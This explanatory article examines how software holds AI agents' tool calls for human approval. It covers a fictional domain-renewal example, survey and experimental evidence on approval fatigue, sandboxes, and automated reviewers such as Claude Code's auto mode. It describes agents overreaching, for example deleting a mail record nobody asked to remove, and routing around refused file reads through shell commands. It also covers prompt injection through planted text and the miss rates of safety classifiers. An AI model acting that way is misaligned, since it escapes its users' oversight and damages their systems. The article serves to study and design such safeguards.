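# Designing Human Approval of AI Agent Actions: What People Approve and What They Are Shown

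## What an approval request contains and what a designer can vary

Human approval is a control in which software holds back an AI agent's action until a person allows it. It is common in coding assistants, in chatbots with access to a mailbox, and in business systems that can cancel orders or change a database. The designer decides how much one approval permits and what the person sees before giving it, and products differ widely on both.

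*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software to call and run outside tools. The model only produces text, and some of that text consists of tool calls. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for one operation, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a message to another program, or a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness acts, so the harness is the natural place to pause for human approval. According to *Configure permissions*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only influence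 what the model tries to do.

### A task with twelve tool calls

Suppose a small fictional company, Larkfield, tells an agent to renew its web domain, point it at a new server and inform the staff. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the public directory that turns a name like larkfield.example into the address of a server, and each entry in it is a record. The agent makes these calls:

1. Look up the domain's expiry date and renewal price at the registrar, the firm that sells domains.
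2. Put a one-year renewal in the registrar's shopping cart.
3. Pay $24 for the cart with the company card.
4. List the domain's current DNS records.
5. Look up the new server's address and setup notes at the hosting company.
6. Check that the new server answers.
7. Change the record for larkfield.example to the new address.
8. Change the record for www.larkfield.example to the new address.
9. Delete the record for mail.larkfield.example, which still points to the old server.
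10. Look up the staff mailing list.
11. Save a draft email.
12. Send the email.

Five of these have outside effects: the payment (3), the two changed records (7 and 8), the deleted record (9) and the sent email (12). The other seven look something up or prepare something that doesn't commit the company to anything.

The agent found a record that still pointed to the old server and deleted it as a leftover, though nobody had asked it to. Other mail servers use the record's name to find Larkfield's mailboxes, so incoming mail will soon stop. Call 9 is an example of overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The interview and survey study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care both whether the system allows an action and whether the action matches what they wanted, and it recommends that permission systems keep the two separate. Larkfield's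 agent may well have the right to delete records, in which case a reviewer could catch the problem with call 9 only by comparing it with the original instruction, not by checking the agent's access rights.

Practitioners in the same study also cared whether they could undo an action (its reversibility), which varies a good deal among the five calls. Someone can restore the old address in a changed record within minutes, although computers that have already fetched the new entry will keep it for a while. Restoring the deleted record requires a note of what it contained. A refund for the renewal depends on the registrar's terms, and nobody can unsend the email.

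The deletion could also result from an attack. Michael and Roesner point out that instructions to an agent are just another form of data, and that data often contain instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text where the agent will read it, and the model follows the text as if the user had written it. A line planted in the hosting company's setup notes, saying that all records for the old server must be deleted, would produce the same call 9 as an honest mistake, so the approver would see the same request.

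### How the harness pauses a call

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes the approval process. When the model produces a call to a tool such as `delete_record`, the harness checks the approval rule for that tool. The rule can require approval every time, or it can be a small function that inspects the arguments, which are the values in the call. If the call needs approval, the harness looks for a stored decision on it and proceeds if it finds an approval. Otherwise the run stops. The harness gives the surrounding application a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and the application shows them to a person in whatever form its designer has chosen. The application records the answer and restarts the run from its saved state. If the person decides only some of the calls, those can go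 ahead while the rest keep the run on hold.

A paused run can wait a long time for approval because the harness can save it to a file or database. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for developers, lists typical waits of minutes for one kind of approval and months or years for another. A third kind stays open until an expiry time that the developer sets. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with work that may sit for a while, because models, prompts and tool definitions can change in the meantime. The facts behind the request, such as Larkfield's renewal price, can change too. Binding, the technical link that lets only the approved action run under an approval, also matters more when the answer comes late.

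### The parts of a request

A designer first chooses the unit of approval, meaning what one "yes" covers: a call, a group of calls, a plan or a result. The unit is separate from the number of interruptions, though the two are easy to confuse. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of another toolkit, describes a batched mode in which the harness pauses once and lists every call from the model's latest turn that needs review. The person still decides on each call separately, so batching reduces interruptions but the unit is still a single call.

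The trigger determines when the harness stops. It can depend on the tool alone or on the arguments. LangChain's examples are pausing only for file writes outside a chosen folder, or only for database queries that do more than read. Larkfield could pause for any deletion and any payment above $50, and the renewal would then go through unseen.

The model can also ask a question on its own initiative. Anthropic's toolkit documentation treats these clarifying questions separately from calls that no rule has approved. The questions are less reliable because the model must recognise that it ought to ask, whereas a harness rule fires whenever its condition holds. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, models received a standing policy and a task. Their accuracy in asking was about 90% when permission was present, but fell to 79.6% or 64.8%, depending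 on the scoring rule, when it was absent. The test used only 20 cases built from five templates, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

A designer can also vary what the approver sees, in what form, and who wrote it. The sample prompt in Anthropic's current Claude Code manual has a title ("Bash command", after the shell that runs it), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the literal command `npm test` and a notice that the command requires approval. By default, LangChain shows a fixed phrase followed by the tool's name and arguments. The developer can replace this with their own description, either fixed or computed from the call.

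Possible answers go beyond yes and no. LangChain offers four:

- Approve runs the call as the model proposed it.
- Edit runs it with arguments that the reviewer has changed. LangChain advises small changes, since after a large one the model may rethink its approach and run the tool again.
- Reject skips the call and can give the model a reason.
- Respond sends the reviewer's own words back in place of a tool result. It suits tools whose purpose is to put a question to the user. The model receives the reply as a success, so a reviewer who used it to refuse Larkfield's deletion would leave the model with a record that the deletion had worked.

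Comments can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic explains that Claude Code lets the approver attach a note to either answer, but after a "yes" it runs the action before passing the note to the model. An approver who answers "yes, but check with IT before you do this" has therefore approved the action unconditionally. If the approver attaches the same note to a "no", the model receives it as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues from there.

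The last variable is how long an answer holds, which can differ greatly between options with similar wording. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's manual, "Don't ask again" in Claude Code lasted until the end of the session for file edits and permanently, per project and command, for shell commands. In OpenAI's toolkit, a plain approval covers a single call, while "always approve" covers later calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. If Larkfield's approver chose "always approve" at call 7, call 8 and any other record change later in the run would go ahead without a question. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the lasting option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow. Even so, the lasting option in the `npm test` prompt is for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text, so it permits more than the command awaiting approval.

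### The same task under four units of approval

The table shows what Larkfield's approver might see under each unit. In the last three rows, the harness lets the seven harmless calls run without requesting approval. The final column tracks the deletion, the one action the company would want to stop.

| Unit of approval | Requests | What the approver sees | How the deletion appears |
|---|---|---|---|
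| Every call | 12 | One tool name and its arguments at a time, e.g. `update_record`, name `www`, address `203.0.113.25` | The ninth request: `delete_record`, name `mail` |
| A group | 3 | The payment call; the three DNS calls in one list; the email call | The last line in a list of three |
| The plan | 1, before any outside effect | "Renew for one year. Point the domain at the new server and tidy up old records. Tell staff." | Inside "tidy up old records", with no record named |
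| Three results | 3 | The filled cart with its price; all DNS records before and after; the email as staff will read it | A `mail` row on the "before" side with nothing opposite it |

The group and the three results interrupt the approver the same number of times, but the group lists operations, while the results show the state those operations would produce. To show that state, the harness has to work out the new set of records before it changes anything, which takes extra software and some cooperation from the DNS provider. The plan could also be worded differently. If a designer required the agent to name each deletion in every plan, the plan row would look much better. Asking about every call shows the approver the exact deletion, but only after eight other requests, most of them trivial.

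### What existing products ask and show

Most current products are in or near the first row of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Of the 21 products, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 use boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 use written rules. Only 5 of the 59 papers propose a mechanism for approval while the agent runs, so designers have had little research to draw on.

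For each approval mechanism, Wang and colleagues recorded the object of the approval, its granularity, the trigger, the available answers, the information shown, and any measure against approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar requests. The object is most often a single command or call. The information shown ranges from "Allow this action?" with no context, through the raw command and the command with an explanation of its risk, to abstract plans and diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change). Plans and diffs accompany requests to approve plans and file edits, which are less common. A request to approve a single command usually shows one line of raw text.

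Part of the reason is probably technical. Software can compare the old and new versions of an edited file, but nobody knows the full effect of a shell command without running it or computing the effect beforehand.

The survey by Wang and colleagues catalogues features but does not measure whether approvers who see a diff catch more mistakes than approvers who see a command. Its sources were public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of this material; one coded the rest, and the other spot-checked it. Wang and colleagues also say that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That fits poorly with Claude Code's auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

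Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from academic papers, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Only 3 of the 21 proposals rely on the user to judge actions at run time, compared with 4 of the 5 commercial agents. The count of 3 excludes systems that ask the user only after an automatic check has found a violation, so more than three of the proposals may show a prompt at some point. The two surveys agree that companies ask the user, while researchers mostly try to avoid asking.

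Hands-on trials also revealed behaviour that would not show up in a survey of documentation. The Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, it created a draft without requesting approval. Michael and Roesner found an entry in the browser's log that marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The user had chosen to be asked and could enforce that choice only by cutting off access to the tool, although a designer could defend letting drafts through because they do little harm.

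Of the five agents, only ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no run-time approval, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser. The problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was how long an approval lasted. A user who allowed it to delete files in a folder could not withdraw the permission within the app, and an old session kept the permission when reopened. The only lasting remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where these exist, and uninstalling the app.

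## Asking for approval of every tool call

Coding agents come close to the first row of Larkfield's table, though they don't ask about the most harmless calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compared the default rules of six coding agents. All six read files in the project folder without asking. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before writing there, but Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor do not. Outside the folder, the defaults range from Cursor, which allows everything, to Gemini CLI and Copilot, which refuse.

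These rules cover only the file tools that the harness provides. For shell commands, the harness compares the command's text with a list of patterns, then runs the command, refuses it or asks the user for approval. Five of the six products ship with such a list, from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. A session can still run to hundreds of steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, nobody could start a large task and walk away under Claude Code's original default, which was to ask about file writes and shell commands.

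### The case for asking about each call

The main advantage is that a person can refuse a call before it does any damage. When the harness pauses at call 9, the mail record still exists, and a refusal leaves Larkfield's mail working. Mistakes that get past this point can be hard or impossible to undo. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the loss was wholly or partly permanent, and in another 29% the repair took considerable work. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People rarely post about files they restored easily, so the share of permanent losses among all such mistakes is probably lower.

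A per-call request also shows the approver the operation and its arguments, so they don't have to rely on the agent's summary of what it intends. This matters most for effects that don't appear in the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code the agent delivers.

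An approver can see the exact text of a command and still learn little about its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command also copies the user's login key and changes the shell's settings, but the approver sees only a routine build. Similarly, Larkfield's request, `delete_record` with the name `mail`, describes the operation precisely but doesn't show that the mailboxes depend on that record.

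*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most favourable test of per-call approval. In one arm, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant asked for approval of each of its 18 actions in plain language, naming the data, the recipient or the amount. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

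The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that approvers allow, which is about 40% here if overreach counts as forbidden. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted requests that they allow, which is 94% here. Evaluating an approval step requires both rates, because a person who refused every request would have an unsafe approval rate of 0% but would also block every legitimate request.

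One action accounts for much of the overreach that participants approved. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it looks helpful and costs nothing. Only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Eleven or 12 approved each of the other five actions, which included reading bank transactions and buying a lounge pass. Without the phone call, the unsafe approval rate falls to 32%. So people outside the industry can use per-call requests to stop a good deal of overreach, at least when the requests are few and readable.

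### What a 97% approval rate can tell

In daily use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

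That concession weakens the inference a good deal. Suppose that 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. A careful approver refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless requests that the task didn't need, and so approves 97%. A careless approver who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets nine or ten of the harmful ones through. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful,

overall approval rate = *h* × unsafe approval rate + (1 − *h*) × legitimate approval rate.

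When *h* is close to zero, the first term almost disappears, and the overall rate mostly measures how people treat harmless requests. The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, but better models may also have made fewer objectionable requests.

Anthropic supports its reading by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that the same users are willing to say no, but not that they should have rejected more commands, since a plan contains more choices that a user might want to change.

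People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that asking so often is too much of a burden. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with the permission checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic usage study, that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment where this is sensible. The 97% doesn't include calls that run without a prompt.

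### An experiment with one dangerous command

Measuring the unsafe approval rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic used a test with a known dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything harmful.

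The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one side blocked, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
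| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed (the right-hand cells). Adding this kind of human approval after the reviewer would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. These figures suggest that reducing the number of prompts and changing nothing else would still leave a weak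 control.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the article that announced auto mode as the default on several of its plans, so it stood to benefit from a wide gap. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in the same sessions. The text calls the participants professional testers, but the chart's caption, quoted in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them paid developers, who would be more likely to recognise a destructive command.

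A more basic problem is that the testers weren't working in their own projects, and had no files, customers or colleagues to protect. Nothing in the study environment could do damage, and some testers may have approved calls because they assumed this. People in a familiar project might be more careful because they know which folder holds the only copy of something. But they also have deadlines and may answer far more prompts in a day, which would make them less careful.

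Low stakes alone are a less convincing explanation because Yan's participants also supervised a simulation with nothing to lose, yet they blocked about 60% of the overreach. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way. Yan's participants saw prompts in plain language, and their only job was to answer 18 requests, more than a third of which deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw a single bad request among routine ones. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap a clearer prompt would close.

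Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from real projects. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which took place in May and June 2026 on accounts that allow such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages would be much lower across all use, including sessions that were not flagged.

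Anthropic took a more favourable view of human approvers in its earlier article, writing that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully. It reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch overreach in their own work, though nobody knows how much they miss. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated reviewer also let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

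The experiment is therefore good evidence that per-call approval can fail badly when dangerous requests are rare and the approver is busy with something else. The 13.6% figure comes from testers in a borrowed environment, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for a company's own engineers.

### Earlier research on repeated warnings

The decline over a session fits earlier research on security warnings. Researchers had described habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, in computer users well before agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Larissa Salerno and colleagues, briefly reviews this work. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that Android users gave permission screens limited attention and had limited understanding of them. Vance and colleagues followed people over time with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments, and reported in 2018 that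 repeated exposure to warnings reduced attention to them.

Other studies found that the form of a warning affects how people respond. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, found less habituation when a warning kept changing its appearance. Coding agents' prompts, by contrast, look much the same whether the command lists files or deletes them. Judging a command is harder than judging a browser warning because the approver also has to compare the command with the task.

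### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could tick several statements, so the groups overlap. About a third look mainly at the file named in the request, and a quarter look mainly at the command or title.

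The same people read some requests more closely than others. Of them, 76.6% check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when the request is unexpected. When asked which permissions they would never grant, 61.7% chose access to sensitive data, 56.1% administrator rights and 23.4% deletion. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, but an agent with that access can still read secrets that are later leaked. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified.

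Familiarity and time pressure reduce this care. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another complained that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and a third interviewee said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. People also looked less closely when working in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. This is reasonable if the sandbox enforces those limits.

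The survey relied on volunteers from professional networks and online communities, who reported their own habits. A practitioner may sincerely believe he reads every request and still miss an important one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about this kind of lapse. Several described approving commands or sending short corrections while caring only whether the end result worked. Some did this deliberately on unimportant tasks. Others recognised the lapse only after something had visibly gone wrong, so asking people whether they pay attention will miss part of the problem.

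The survey by Wu and colleagues goes further by comparing how the same people review an agent's code and how they review its actions. They recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid research panel, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and implausibly fast answers. The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. The survey asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review.

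Sixty-four percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For any single type, only a minority did so, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do so for at least one type (61%, compared with 67% of the others), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

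Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both what they hear about and how they approve. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. A survey at one point in time can't explain these patterns, but they give little support to the idea that a warning or a training course would fix a weak approval step.

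Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four of the types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something definite to check, but people who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer who has seen `npm test` run forty times in a project gains little from studying it again. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and interrupt when it goes wrong. That catches an agent that is drifting off course, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion or an email. The survey also didn't cover which actions respondents had already exempted from approval, so two people with the same answers may face very different requests.

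Developers' reasons for stepping in suggest another weakness of approving one call at a time. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The usual prompt shows the command but not the task, so approvers must rely on memory to notice a mismatch between the two, which is the most common problem.

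### What a refusal stops

Refusing a call stops only that call. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. If Larkfield's approver refuses the deletion of the mail record, the agent may next propose changing it to the new server's address. That request looks like the two legitimate changes before it, but it would also stop the mail.

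Rules that refuse actions have the same weakness. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the rules for the built-in file tools didn't cover agents' shell commands. For instance, an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print the file's contents with a shell command.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. At Larkfield, ruling out the approach would mean an instruction to leave the mail settings alone, which the harness would have to enforce on every later call that touches them. A note attached to the refusal is easier to build, but it relies on the model to comply. Claude Code does something similar when its automated reviewer blocks a call, returning the refusal with Anthropic's instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

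## Choosing which calls need a person at all

Most of an agent's calls look something up or make a change that nobody would mind. If the harness lets these through without approval, the approver gets fewer requests and each one is more likely to matter. Wu and colleagues recommend sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk ones proceed, risky ones wait for approval and some are never allowed. The sorting is the hard part, because any call the harness wrongly treats as low-risk runs without a person reviewing it.

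### Exempting calls by what they can change

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific workflows. Its agents can read logs, query documentation, and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. They always need confirmation to submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the home directory. That directory holds the shell's startup file and the agent's own configuration, so a single unapproved write there could change what the agent is allowed to do.

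At Larkfield, a similar rule would leave the approver only the five calls with outside effects. Wu and colleagues suggest going further by providing checkpoints and rollback, so that developers can undo an unwanted effect instead of catching it beforehand. Rollback works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The harness could save a copy of the mail record before deleting it, and restoring it would take a minute, but Larkfield would discover the problem only when somebody noticed a missing email.

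The harness can also look for dangerous patterns in a command's text, as most coding agents do. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they can't judge whether an action suits the task. For example, Wang and colleagues note that deleting all `.tmp` files in a project is safe or unsafe depending on how the project uses them. Users also write exceptions that defeat the rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. Many of these rules let any Python script run, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

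### Asking at the edge of a sandbox

The harness can run a command in a sandbox and ask a person only when the command needs to reach something outside, instead of judging the command by its text. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, and it doesn't compare the harm done with and without the sandbox, so the figure doesn't show whether sandboxing improved safety.

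Anthropic's sandbox uses the operating system to enforce two limits. A command can change files only in the working folder, and it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. Both limits are necessary. An agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's login keys if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could alter files to escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

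The limits also apply to any program that the command starts, so the malicious package hidden behind `cargo build` could not change the shell's settings or send a key to an unapproved server.

Sandboxing an agent doesn't remove all risk. Anthropic warns that data can leak through whatever network access the sandbox permits, and that an agent that can write to a project folder can still damage the code in it. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands also doesn't restrict the agent's built-in file tools or its connections to outside services.

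Those connections matter most for a task like Larkfield's. The payment, the DNS changes and the email all act on other companies' systems, so the approver would still receive all five requests even if the agent ran in a sandbox. Sandboxing reduces approval requests the most in programming, where much of the work stays on one machine.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic described its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and its current manual lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The user's own rules still come first. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the harness applies any rule that says "never" or "ask" before the reviewer gets the call. The remaining calls fall into three tiers, which Anthropic sets out in its March article:

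1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once, as do calls that match the user's "always allow" rules. The harness suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip review.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, the model that does the reviewing. This includes shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project, calls to outside services and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

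The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the harness runs it. If it blocks the call, it gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An agent that has gone wrong might sway the classifier with persuasive reasons for its action, such as a claim that the user approved it earlier. Tool results are the usual route for prompt injection, so withholding them keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. A separate check scans the results before the agent receives them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

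Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it perform worse on cases of overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

At Larkfield, the classifier would receive the original instruction and the call `delete_record`, with the name `mail`, but not the setup notes that might have prompted the deletion. It treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block this call. But it wouldn't have the list of DNS records from call 4, so it couldn't check whether the record was really a leftover. Anthropic accepts this limitation, although it has since given the classifier some facts that the software can gather independently. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work in a code repository,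 the classifier now receives the repository's current status.

After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the session to manual approval. If nobody is there to answer, the harness ends the run. These limits depend on how many calls are blocked, so they don't pick out the most dangerous calls for a person to review. If the classifier wrongly allows a call, no person sees it unless the user has written an "ask" rule that covers it.

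### What the error rates measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary calls by its own employees, on real cases of overreach and on artificial attempts to send data out:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of ordinary calls blocked from about 850 to about 40, but more than doubles the share of overreach missed. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent making only harmless calls would make about 5,000 of them before reaching 20 blocks, so auto mode would rarely interrupt the user during routine work.

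The 17% comes from about nine missed cases out of 52, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The ordinary calls all came from one company's staff. Both rates date from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so current rates may differ.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

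*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ambiguity with 128 tasks that made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Among the calls that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result suggests the error rate depends heavily on how precisely users word their instructions.

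The test also exposed a gap in the second tier. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions on clean-up tasks, where agents often edited a file that records the state of a system because the usual command wasn't available. Suppose Larkfield kept its DNS records in a project file that another program published automatically. Deleting the mail record would be an ordinary file edit, and the change would go live without review. A designer who exempts a folder therefore needs to know what other software does with the files in it.

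Anthropic arranged two outside tests involving deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In Trajectory Labs' test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves.

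Anthropic's evidence from real use is its comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant 7 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level. The result may reflect users' own choice of mode or mistakes by the grading model. It also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer than it was.

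### How OpenAI and other companies route approvals

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can combine a sandbox with an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios would differ in another company with another sandbox.

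OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review* shows that this reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. It receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. A reviewer like this could look at Larkfield's list of DNS records before deciding about the deletion, but it could also read an instruction planted in the setup notes. The two companies tested their reviewers on different cases, so we can't tell from their published error rates which design is better.

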